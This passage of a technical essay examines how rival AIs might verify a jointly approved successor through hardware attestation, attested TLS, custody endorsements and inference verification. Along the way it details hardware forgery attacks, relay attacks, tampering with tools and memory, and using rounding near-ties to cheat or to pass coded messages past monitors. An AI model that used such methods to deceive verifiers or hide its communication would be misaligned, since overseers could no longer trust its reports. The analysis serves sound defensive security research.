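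De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped the writes that set up a virtual machine's memory map, which gave them access to the place where TDX stores the machine's launch measurement. They replaced their own virtual machine's measurement with that of a legitimate one, and the processor signed it. Intel offers a stronger mode, with cryptographic checks on memory, that would stop them from tampering with other people's virtual machines but not from forging the measurement of their own, which is all B needs to do.

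DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail because it runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down so that old lab equipment could keep up. Someone has to visit the server briefly to install the device, but the rest of the attack runs in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first interposer attack to alter what an up-to-date TDX system holds in memory, rather than only read it.

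### What patches can repair

| Attack | Access required | What it forged | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Control of the server's software, plus a device on its memory costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX reports (both) and TDX reports (TEE.fail) | Intel and AMD call such attacks out of scope |
| BadFuse, the attack by Shen and Qin | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD reports for any firmware version, on Milan processors | AMD published a security brief on the flaw that gave the researchers their way in |
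| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | AMD reports | AMD issued a fix |
| BreakFAST | Control of the hypervisor | AMD reports | AMD acknowledged it and registered two vulnerabilities |
| DDRop | Control of the server's software, plus a brief visit to install a $159 device | Intel TDX reports | The researchers told Intel and AMD in advance; both companies exclude physical attacks |
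| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | AMD reports | AMD dated its own firmware fix August 2026 and planned to send server makers an update in December |

A patch can make AMD's reports trustworthy again, because A can reject any report signed with a key for older firmware. This remedy doesn't work against physical attacks that exploit the design of the memory encryption, because there is no fixed version for A to require.

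Patches also arrive late. Researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025 and BreakFAST that September. They then found Mior, which the fix for Fabricked doesn't address. Mior became public about a month before server makers were due to receive their update. Giersfeld and colleagues regard Fabricked and BreakFAST as part of a class of attacks on the connections within the chip, so more may follow.

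Intel's software has flaws too. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 security notices covering over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). Some of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet.

The academic researchers told the manufacturers about the flaws they had found, but B would have every reason to keep such a flaw secret until the handover. A can therefore conclude only that a fully patched machine resists the attacks that somebody has disclosed, not that it is safe.

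### The company that certifies the keys

Even with flawless chips, A would have to trust the manufacturer, which could certify a key that isn't inside any chip. Whoever held that key could sign reports for a machine that doesn't exist.

The manufacturer may also have copies of the keys in real chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor they ship, because they need it to issue each chip's credentials, though its author calls this speculative. If the claim is right, someone who obtained the manufacturer's records could forge reports without building an interposer or finding a flaw.

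A government could demand those records in secret. The same essay gives the example of US national security letters, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters cover only certain kinds of records, so a demand for signing keys might require a different legal order, but A would be no more likely to hear about it.

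This problem is worse when the rivals come from different countries. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If the Chinese AI in *AI 2027* accepted their signatures as proof that its American rival had switched to Consensus-1, it would be trusting that the US government hadn't interfered. Requiring signatures from two American companies wouldn't help much, because the same government could pressure both.

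Two signatures would help more if one came from a manufacturer in each country, because neither government could forge both just by ordering its own company to cooperate. But B would still have the machines and could physically attack the other country's chip. Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs come from different galaxies, so there is no manufacturer that both have reason to trust.

### If someone can forge signatures without a key

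Attestation also assumes that nobody can compute a valid signature without the private key. If this mathematical assumption is false, no hardware can make up for it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

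The statement doesn't name any algorithm, so it doesn't show that attestation signatures have failed. According to the statement, the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods. AMD's attestation uses one of these, an elliptic-curve signature scheme called ECDSA, but the older methods differ from each other, and a weakness in one needn't affect another.

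Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies won't publish their methods, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research. They have good reasons, but this secrecy means a few organisations can know about a mathematical weakness while everyone else keeps using the affected systems. If B's AI discovered how to forge ECDSA signatures, A might learn of it only after the handover.

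Post-quantum attestation would replace the processor's signature on the report, the manufacturer's signatures on the certificates, and the signatures on the firmware. The hashes used as measurements could stay, because quantum computers are expected to threaten good hash functions much less.

Existing chips would be difficult to convert completely. On AMD's processors, for example, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the first firmware the security processor loads, and that code can't be changed after manufacture. If the signature scheme failed, an attacker could load false firmware before any newer protection started. The rivals might therefore need new chips, as they do for other reasons in AI Futures' scenario.

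Signatures based only on hash functions look attractive for a handover. Attestation already depends on hashes for its measurements, so A would have to trust little more than it already does. These signatures are much longer, at least 7,856 bytes in the US government's standard compared with 96 bytes for an ECDSA signature of the size AMD uses. The extra length is a nuisance for a service that makes millions of connections a day, but it hardly matters when two AIs are deciding who will control the world's factories. The rivals could also require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that B would have to break both to forge a report.

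A better signature scheme would not have stopped Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior or DDRop, because in those attacks a genuine processor produced a genuine signature on a false measurement. A post-quantum key could also leak from a badly protected processor, as Intel's key did.

### Whether a guarded data centre is enough

The usual reply to physical attacks is that strangers can't get into a data centre, which *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats as a serious argument. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An attacker using TEE.fail there would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a working server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably notice. A cloud company also has a strong commercial reason not to attack its customers, since one whistleblower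 could ruin its reputation.

For an ordinary customer, this is a good argument. If a hospital trusts Google as a company but worries about a dishonest technician or another customer on the same server, guards and encrypted memory together protect it well. The hospital doesn't need the chip to withstand a determined attack by Google.

A does need that, because B runs the data centre. The guards and technicians work for B, and they may be robots under B's control, in which case there is nobody to blow the whistle. B's reputation won't restrain it either if the fraud leaves A unable to retaliate. The software attacks require control of the hypervisor or start-up firmware, which an operator has without entering the building.

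A neutral data centre would be better, but only if somebody also protected the equipment before it arrived. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant an interposer or swap in altered memory modules during delivery. The machine would then be compromised before the data centre's guards could protect it.

Guarding the successor's machines also doesn't protect the keys in other machines. B could buy a processor of the same model, extract its key in a private laboratory and use that key to sign reports about a machine anywhere. Chuang and colleagues describe a defence in which users accept reports only from particular processors that they know are in secure places. A would then need someone other than B to provide a custody endorsement, a signed statement of who physically controls each processor.

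## Tying the report to the machine one is dealing with

B doesn't need to forge a report if it can show A a true one from a different machine. Suppose B keeps two computers. The front machine runs B's old agent and gives orders to B's factories. The back-room machine runs the agreed successor and controls nothing.

1. A sends the front machine a nonce, 4817, and asks for a report.
2. The front machine passes 4817 to the back-room machine.
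3. The back-room machine signs a report containing the successor's hash and the number 4817.
4. The front machine sends that report to A.
5. A follows the signature back to the chip's manufacturer, finds the hash it expects and finds its own nonce. Every check succeeds.

Security researchers call this a relay attack. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting client programs, lists it separately from tampering and forgery. The signing key is safe inside a genuine chip, the measurement is accurate and the report is fresh. But the report describes the back-room machine, and A takes it to describe the front one.

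### The cuckoo attack

In 2008, Bryan Parno described the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, naming it after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. In his example, a woman asks her PC's TPM for a report to find out whether the PC is infected. Malware on the PC forwards her request over the internet to a TPM in the attacker's computer. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key that signed the report belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

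Parno wrote out the user's reasoning in formal logic and derived the contradiction that the PC both is and isn't trustworthy. He attributed this to the premise that a computer contains whichever TPM it reports having.

Disconnecting the PC from the network does not solve the problem, even though the malware can no longer reach the other TPM. The attacker owns that TPM and can extract its key by taking it apart. Malware that contains the key can then imitate the TPM without a network connection.

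The verifier could instead time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if an answer arrives *t* seconds after the question, the device that answered is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. The TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, so the limit was at least 75,000 km. That excludes nowhere on Earth, where no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. Subtracting the usual signing time doesn't help enough, because that time varied considerably and each millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 km. Faster chips would tighten the limit, but B's two machines may be in the same building.

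### Tying a report to a connection

Someone who checks a machine usually wants to exchange data with it too. Several products therefore combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, in a design called attested TLS. A relay attack, in which one machine passes off another's attestation report as its own, works against attested TLS only if the relaying machine can read and answer what the checker sends.

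In TLS, two sides agree on a secret over a line that anyone can read. A toy version uses the public numbers 5 and 23. A secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The back-room machine secretly picks 15 and sends 19, calculated in the same way. A then raises 19 to the 6th power and the machine raises 8 to the 15th. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. With the much larger numbers that TLS uses, an eavesdropper who sees the numbers sent can't work out the secret.

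If the front machine passes these numbers along, A and the back-room machine share the secret 2, and the front machine carries traffic it can't read. To read the traffic, it has to run two separate connections. If it picks 3 for both and sends out 10, it shares the secret 6 with A and the secret 5 with the back-room machine. If the report had to include a hash of the connection's secret, the back-room machine would sign a hash of 5, A would expect a hash of 6, and the relay would fail.

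The products put other things in the report. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven options for what to include when a protocol attests during connection setup. Four were single values: the random number that every TLS client sends, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and a number derived from the client's opening message. The other three were combinations of these.

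They used ProVerif, a program that takes a mathematical model of a protocol and searches for attacks by someone who can read, block and alter every message. They tested whether a client that accepts a piece of evidence always holds the same connection secret as the server that produced it. None of the seven candidates prevented relays.

If a report contains only the client's random number, the front machine can defeat it without stealing anything, by forwarding the number as in the exchange with 4817. Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because a server has to sign part of the conversation with the matching private key during set-up, so the front machine needs a copy of that key. It might get one if the software leaks the key or if somebody installed the key from outside.

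The affected products included Meta's AI system for WhatsApp, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and Cocos AI, a platform for computing on data from several owners. The flaw in Cocos AI is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10, according to vuln.today's *CVE 2026 33697* (2026).

Meta had already hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review its system, but the reviewers missed the attack. Sardar (2026) points out in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that they hadn't used formal methods. Meta's updated specification uses an attestation nonce together with the public key. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) still considered both that specification and Contrast vulnerable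 in September. Another company, Privasys, had by then stopped attesting during set-up.

They also compare the score of 7.5 with the 5.9 for Fabricked, the attack on AMD's start-up process, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of the technology. The scores are poor evidence for this. WireTap and TEE.fail have no score, because the chipmakers exclude physical attacks, and the attack is rated as highly complex in the record for Cocos AI.

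### Why the evidence comes too early

TLS makes its keys in stages. Once each side has sent its opening number, both can compute the shared secret and, from it, temporary keys for the rest of the set-up. The server then sends its certificate, signs the conversation so far and sends a closing message. The key that encrypts A's data depends on everything up to and including that closing message. In Cocos AI's design, the attestation report is inside the certificate, so the machine must sign the report before the data key exists.

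Sardar and his co-authors propose changing the server's signature so that it ties the report to the temporary keys. They believe attestation during set-up can't do better than this. The temporary key on A's side encrypts only A's own closing message, but A cares about the data that follows.

The alternative is to finish the connection first and attest afterwards. TLS lets both ends of a finished connection derive an extra number, called an exporter value, from the connection's secrets. The machine puts a hash of this number in its report, and A compares it with the hash it computes itself. The front machine's two connections have different exporter values, so a report from the back room doesn't match A's connection, even if the certificate key has been stolen. A can also repeat the check without reconnecting, which a long-running successor would need. This repair was still undergoing formal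 analysis in April 2026, according to Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina object that the first data would flow before attestation finishes. A can avoid this by sending nothing valuable until then. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes software that automatically holds back the client's closing message and data until it has verified evidence about the server's opening number, and drops them if the check fails. This works as long as the secret behind the opening number stays inside the protected machine.

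However, no binding works if the operator can read the successor's memory. B could let the back-room machine genuinely pass the check, then copy the connection's keys to the front machine.

### Is attestation itself at fault?

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in one way of building a protocol, not in attestation itself. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative. In Anjuna's design, a verifier first attests each machine and gives a secret to those that pass. The machines use that secret to authenticate their connections, so a machine that never passed attestation cannot authenticate.

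He is right about attestation, since the chips in a relay attack do exactly what their makers promise. His alternative avoids the problem less fully than he suggests, because it fails if the secret leaks from a machine that passed. B likewise needs a leaked key to attack the better versions of attested TLS.

How likely a key is to leak depends on the attacker. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that when a report includes the server's public key, a relay attack requires a stolen key, and that stealing one requires physical access if the protected software has no bugs. Sardar and colleagues reply that a key can also be guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that weren't random enough while signalling success, and software might use those numbers to generate its keys. The Cocos AI developers accept that their design relied entirely on one key staying secret, though they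 still consider it difficult to extract.

Since B has physical control of the machine, A should assume that B can get the key. Sakurai's remedy is to establish that the machine is somewhere the attacker can't reach.

### Whose building the processor stands in

Location also matters when both machines are genuine. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects a connection from one machine to another that runs identical software. Sardar and two co-authors found such attacks in Intel's method of combining attestation with TLS and in a draft internet standard. If the second machine is in B's laboratory, A has a valid connection to a successor whose memory B can read.

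An attestation report identifies the kind of processor that signed it, but not where that processor is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that its author could download Google's published firmware, start it on a machine in his basement and get an Intel TDX report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

The simplest remedy is a list of approved processors. Each chip has a unique identifier that appears in its reports or in the manufacturer's certificate, and A accepts only identifiers on the list. In Sakurai's version, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and checking it adds about five milliseconds. A key stolen from a chip that isn't on the list is useless, because the manufacturer's certificate ties every key to the chip it came from. His prototype handles Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though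 he could test the Arm version only in emulation.

Intel has its own form of custody endorsement, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define it as a signed statement that the machine with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. The owner or someone acting for the owner signs it, not Intel. A verifier compares the identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence and, if they match, learns the owner's name.

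Resetting a machine to its factory state gives it a new identifier, so old endorsements no longer match it. This is useful if somebody may have extracted the machine's key before the reset. However, there is no built-in way to withdraw a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the issuer chooses otherwise. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

The software is new. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced a first release that could only extract identifiers. According to Sakurai, Intel was shipping the system with its standard attestation software by September 2026. The system covers only Intel's processors, but AMD offers cloud companies a comparable service, certifying that a signing key belongs to a particular provider. Microsoft's Azure also signs a statement that a virtual machine runs in Azure.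 Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines when the essay on physical integrity appeared.

Proof of Cloud doesn't depend on the operator's word alone. Secret Network, which had accepted a forged report in the WireTap demonstration, and three other blockchain projects announced a joint effort on it after TEE.fail. Several organisations keep a shared register that links processors to physical locations, and a new entry needs a majority vote. The plan has three levels:

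- At level 1, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular processor.
- Level 2 adds cryptographic evidence that links the processor to a TPM in the data centre. *Mind the Gap* describes this method as combining the chip manufacturer's root of trust with the data centre operator's.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring.

Only level 1 was working when the essay on physical integrity described the project, and the public couldn't yet search the register.

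### Rivals who share no trusted operator

All these schemes were designed for a customer who trusts whoever controls the building where the machines are kept, so B's endorsement of machines in its own data centre gives A no assurance. Level 2 of Proof of Cloud has the same weakness when B is the data centre operator. A neutral company could sign instead, but Parno observed that a trusted third party only moves the problem, because it too has to find out which chip is in which machine.

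Proof of Cloud comes closest to what rivals need, since Sakurai describes it as a register for participants who distrust one another. A and B would have to change its voting rule to give each of them a veto, because under majority voting B could add a laboratory machine by winning over enough of the other members.

Two AIs with robots may be less limited by the scaling problem described in the essay on physical integrity, which is that there are too many processors to witness each one. If a successor runs on a million processors and each takes ten minutes to inspect, 2,000 inspectors would finish in about 83 hours.

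It is less obvious which identifiers those inspectors should record. Sardar and colleagues list as an open question how a verifier should learn the legitimate identifiers. If A's inspector requests a machine's identifier over an ordinary cable, the machine can relay the request to a processor in B's laboratory. The inspector would then put the laboratory's processor on the approved list instead of the one in the machine being inspected.

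Parno preferred a special port wired directly to the security chip, so that no software on the computer could intercept the question. He thought manufacturers were unlikely to add one because of the cost and cooperation required. Rivals ordering new chips for the successor anyway could specify such a port. A would still have to examine the chip at the end of the wire, since an imitation loaded with an extracted key would give the same answers.

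A also has to keep watching the processors after it inspects them, because B could move an approved one to a laboratory the next day and a five-year endorsement would still be valid. If A signs the endorsements itself and makes each one expire after a day, it can stop renewing a machine's endorsement as soon as its inspectors lose sight of the machine. For this to work, the inspectors have to stay in the building, which leads to sites that both rivals guard.

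Even then, a successor that A can see, touch and question may control nothing. A's own factories can reject orders from a machine that hasn't passed attestation. B's factories are harder to check, because B built the computers that determine which orders the factories follow, and B could leave those computers accepting orders from the old agent. A's inspectors would have to trace the cables from the successor's machines to those factories, look for radio links and other cables, and check the software in the factories' controllers.

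## Identifying a neural network and everything that steers it

Suppose A has confirmed that a genuine report came from the right machine and recognises the hash of every program on that machine. Those programs only run the successor's neural network. The network's goals lie mostly in its weights, which the programs load as data, and a few sentences added before its input can change what it does. A's reference values therefore have to cover the network and everything else that shapes its actions.

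### What to measure

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists what a commercial provider would have to fix in advance before anyone could say which model had answered a request. The list includes the weights, their number format, the hidden instructions and the rules for choosing and ending a reply. An agent that runs factories also has tools, a long-term memory and permissions. B could cheat through any of them:

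| Component | What B could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Train the network for one more night |
| Number format | Round 16-bit weights to 4 bits |
| Inference code, which runs the network | Skip some layers, or drop the oldest part of the input |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbered units called tokens | Swap the numbers for "paperclip" and "thumbtack" |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | Add a sentence |
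| Sampling rule and random seed | Try seeds until the network picks the option B prefers |
| Stopping rule | Cut off a reply before its last condition |
| Tools | Replace a stock-counting tool with one that miscounts |
| Memory | Insert a false record |
| Permissions | Let the successor command A's factories but only advise B's |

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models, from Google, Mistral and Alibaba, a one-sentence system prompt saying that they were LLaMA, an assistant developed by Meta. When asked who they were, the models usually gave the false identity, though some occasionally contradicted it. The prompt did not change the models' weights, so the hashes of those weights also stayed the same.

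Altering a tool can have the same effect without any change to the prompt. Suppose the successor keeps the stock at 600 paperclips and 400 thumbtacks, and B alters the counting tool so that it reports only half the thumbtacks. The successor sees 200 and orders more until the tool reports 400, by which point there are 800. The successor has followed its agreed goals exactly, but B has twice the thumbtacks it agreed to. Song's scheme explicitly doesn't cover whether outside tools return true answers, so A would have to check the tools' code and the sensors behind them separately.

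### An agent that learns

As soon as the successor stores one memory, the hash of its memory changes. If it also learns by adjusting its weights, their hash changes too, so after a day of work neither hash matches the one the rivals approved.

One response is to forbid memory between sessions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, start every user's session in a new virtual machine with empty memory and no permanent storage. That suits a chatbot, but an agent that manages factories for centuries has to remember things.

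The rivals could instead approve a starting state and a rule for changing it:

new state = U(old state, input)

U is the update rule, a program that A and B can measure like any other. The machine logs each input and the hash of each new state. To check an entry, A applies U to the old state and the logged input, then compares the hash of the result with the logged hash. B can't make an unlogged change undetected, because the next entry would start from a state that the previous entry didn't produce.

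Logging a memory takes little time or storage, but logging changes to weights takes more because every training step alters billions of numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a log of weight changes for companies that pay a provider to train a model further. AFTUNE saves the network's state every few steps and hashes it. For a model with 14 billion weights, it slowed training by 11% to 28% and stored between 179 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

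A complete log shows only that the agent changed according to the rule. B could still steer the agent by choosing its inputs, without changing U. If B reported every accident at a paperclip factory and none at a thumbtack factory, the successor might reasonably conclude that paperclips are dangerous to make, and every log entry would pass A's check. The rivals therefore also need to agree on who may supply inputs, how far the agent may drift from its starting state, and when both must approve it again.

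### Hashing the model inside a protected machine

The most direct way to find out which model a machine runs is to have a trusted execution environment (TEE) hash the weights as it loads them. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, a model's owner sends encrypted weights to an attested machine, and an auditor sends it encrypted tests. The machine hashes both, runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes.

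When the owner later offers the model to users, another protected machine hashes the weights again and does not start if they differ from the audited ones. With each answer, it signs a statement linking the model, question, answer and audit result. Rivals could use the same procedure, replacing the audited model with the approved successor.

Their prototype ran on an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor. It ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. To fit the model in memory, they had to quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model. A signed statement that the quantised model came from the full one would therefore not be enough for A, which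 would have to approve the quantised weights themselves.

Protected graphics processors have removed most of the slowdown. When Cai and colleagues served a similar model on one, with 64 requests at a time, protection reduced throughput by less than 3%.

The hash is only as trustworthy as the hardware it relies on, and the attacks on Intel and AMD processors all apply here. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration with NVIDIA in which compromising the equipment that runs a model could affect its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on hardware from several manufacturers, but warn that a single compromised machine could then leak the model. Such a leak matters less to rivals who both already have a copy.

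### Testing the answers

A could also ignore the hardware and judge the machine by its output. Customers of commercial services often have no other option, but the method works badly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A statistical test that compares many outputs did better on large models, but failed when the provider used the substitute for only 20% of requests. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

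Unlike these customers, A has the successor's weights and can run the same input itself. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact way to compare two runs using activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces as it works. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the largest activations with the recorded ones. Rounding makes small activations vary from machine to machine but hardly affects large ones. Checking is faster than generating because the verifier can process the whole text at once. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

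*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found two weaknesses in TOPLOC. Its thresholds miss smaller changes such as quantisation. More seriously, its fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. If B's old agent wrote "send all the steel to the thumbtack factory", B could run that sentence through the approved successor and get a perfect fingerprint.

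Their own method checks the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling program adds random noise, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If A and B agree on the random seed, A can reproduce the noise.

Suppose the successor is choosing where to send a shipment, and its scores are 2.0 for "paperclip" and 1.5 for "thumbtack". The temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 0.6, which brings the totals to 2.3 and 2.1. The answer should be "paperclip", so if B's machine reports "thumbtack", there is a gap of 0.2. A averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest machines.

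Machines running the model as claimed chose the same token more than 98% of the time. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a 4-bit quantised version of a model from the original almost perfectly. It also worked when a provider ran the quantised model and adjusted the temperature until its answers looked as likely, on average, as the real model's, which defeats simpler tests.

The test worked less well when the provider and verifier used different graphics processors. For one model, the differences between honest machines were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. A test that averages over thousands of tokens also suits a customer who wants to know whether the service is generally what it claims to be, but B might need to change only one word in the one order that matters, and averaging could miss that.

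### How rounding gives a cheat cover

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and combine the results in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

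A tiny error usually doesn't change the words a model writes. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their ranking, and everything written afterwards may differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

A therefore has to tolerate small differences, and B can exploit this tolerance. Whenever the successor is almost evenly split between paperclips and thumbtacks, B can choose thumbtacks and attribute the choice to rounding. B could also use near-ties to pass coded messages to its old agent while A's monitors are watching. Designers of approximate checks accept some gap of this kind. For instance, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) treats any change within its error budget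 as noise.

Researchers disagree about how much B could do with that gap. *TAO* (2025) measured typical errors between devices of one part in a million to one part in 100,000, and concluded that an attacker would have to coordinate a great many tiny changes to alter an answer. When Jin and colleagues tried such an attack in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many models run, the smallest changes to activations that altered an answer were often about the size of ordinary rounding errors, so no threshold could separate them. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors shrank by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and the attack was easy to distinguish from them. They add that finding such changes takes longer than a user would wait for a reply, though an AI that plans a factory's output for next year doesn't need to reply that quickly.

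A better solution is to remove the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness isn't random. He ran standard software on NVIDIA chips and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever he fixed five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
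- the number of requests processed together

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the fifth is one whole number for each step.

A can check B's record without using the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision of several NVIDIA chips. In one test it reproduced 71 million intermediate values without an error. If the imitation is exact, a mismatch of a single bit shows that B's record is false somewhere, and the pattern of rounding is evidence of which hardware and software B used. But Cankaya tested the program only on a small model with a simpler design than most leading ones, and a few routines for quantised models really are random, because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

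Developers can also make results independent of the number of requests. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced a system's output by about 20%, and reports that DeepSeek claims very little loss with its own. *MarginGate* (2026) achieves this for one kind of model by rechecking only near-ties, which meant repeating 15% to 19% of the steps. Such methods can make A's job harder, because if the number of requests leaves no trace in the results, B could process an unreported request alongside the reported ones, using the approved weights and its own prompt.

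Randomly checking exact records takes little work but, like randomly challenging a machine, rarely catches a brief fraud. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If B falsifies one decisive order among a million, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance of finding it. A would do better to recompute every order that matters before any factory acts on it.

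Recomputation also covers only what B reports. An old agent that keeps no records has nothing for A to check.

### Proving that an answer came from the approved weights

A cryptographic proof lets A check an answer without running the network. B first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them as a hash fixes a file. B then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produce it from the given input and seed.

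The proof turns the whole computation into equations between polynomials, using remainders after division by a prime number. If B has cheated anywhere, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. With the prime 97 and degree 3, a false equation holds at 3 or fewer of the 97 possible points, so a single random test exposes it about 97% of the time. Real systems choose from far more points. B has to commit to its polynomials before it learns which point will be tested, so it can't tailor them to that point.

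These proofs were recently far too slow for serious use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, at more than six minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* described another system.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
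|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 59 seconds for one token after a prompt of 1,024 | About 21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 0.023 seconds per token | 19 seconds |

The FlashProve timings come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a method that needs less computation. According to Solberg, FlashProve is faster in batches, at about 9 seconds per prompt of that length, but by default each proof still checks only one new token. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where it ends. FlashProve also hides the weights from whoever checks the proof, but Sable doesn't. Anthropic needs its own models' weights hidden, but two rivals who already share the weights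 don't need this.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. The rivals could still produce a proof for each important order, though perhaps not for every reasoning step behind it.

Both systems work with whole numbers, so their proofs cover a whole-number version of the model. Song objects that this isn't the model providers run. In Sable's case, the two versions of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token 86% of the time. This mismatch is a serious problem for a company with an existing product, but two rivals designing a new agent could define it in whole numbers from the start and approve that version.

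Song's alternative works with the model as providers run it and proves only a random sample of the computation. Its default settings would let a provider replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model. They would be useless against B, which needs to change only a few words.

When the verifier has the weights, as A does, it can use a method that takes less computation. *Maverick* lets a user with a small computer check the large multiplications that a server does for them. Suppose the server has to multiply a table of weights with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) by the input (5, 6). The answer is (16, 39). Beforehand, the user picks two secret numbers, 7 and 2, and adds 7 times the first row to 2 times the second, which gives (20, 15). When the answer arrives, the user checks that 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 equals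 20 × 5 + 15 × 6. Both are 190. If the server had sent (16, 40), the first sum would have been 192. For the 401-billion-parameter Llama model, the user stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of about 400, and the server does no extra work. Unlike a proof, though, this check convinces only the user who holds the secret numbers.

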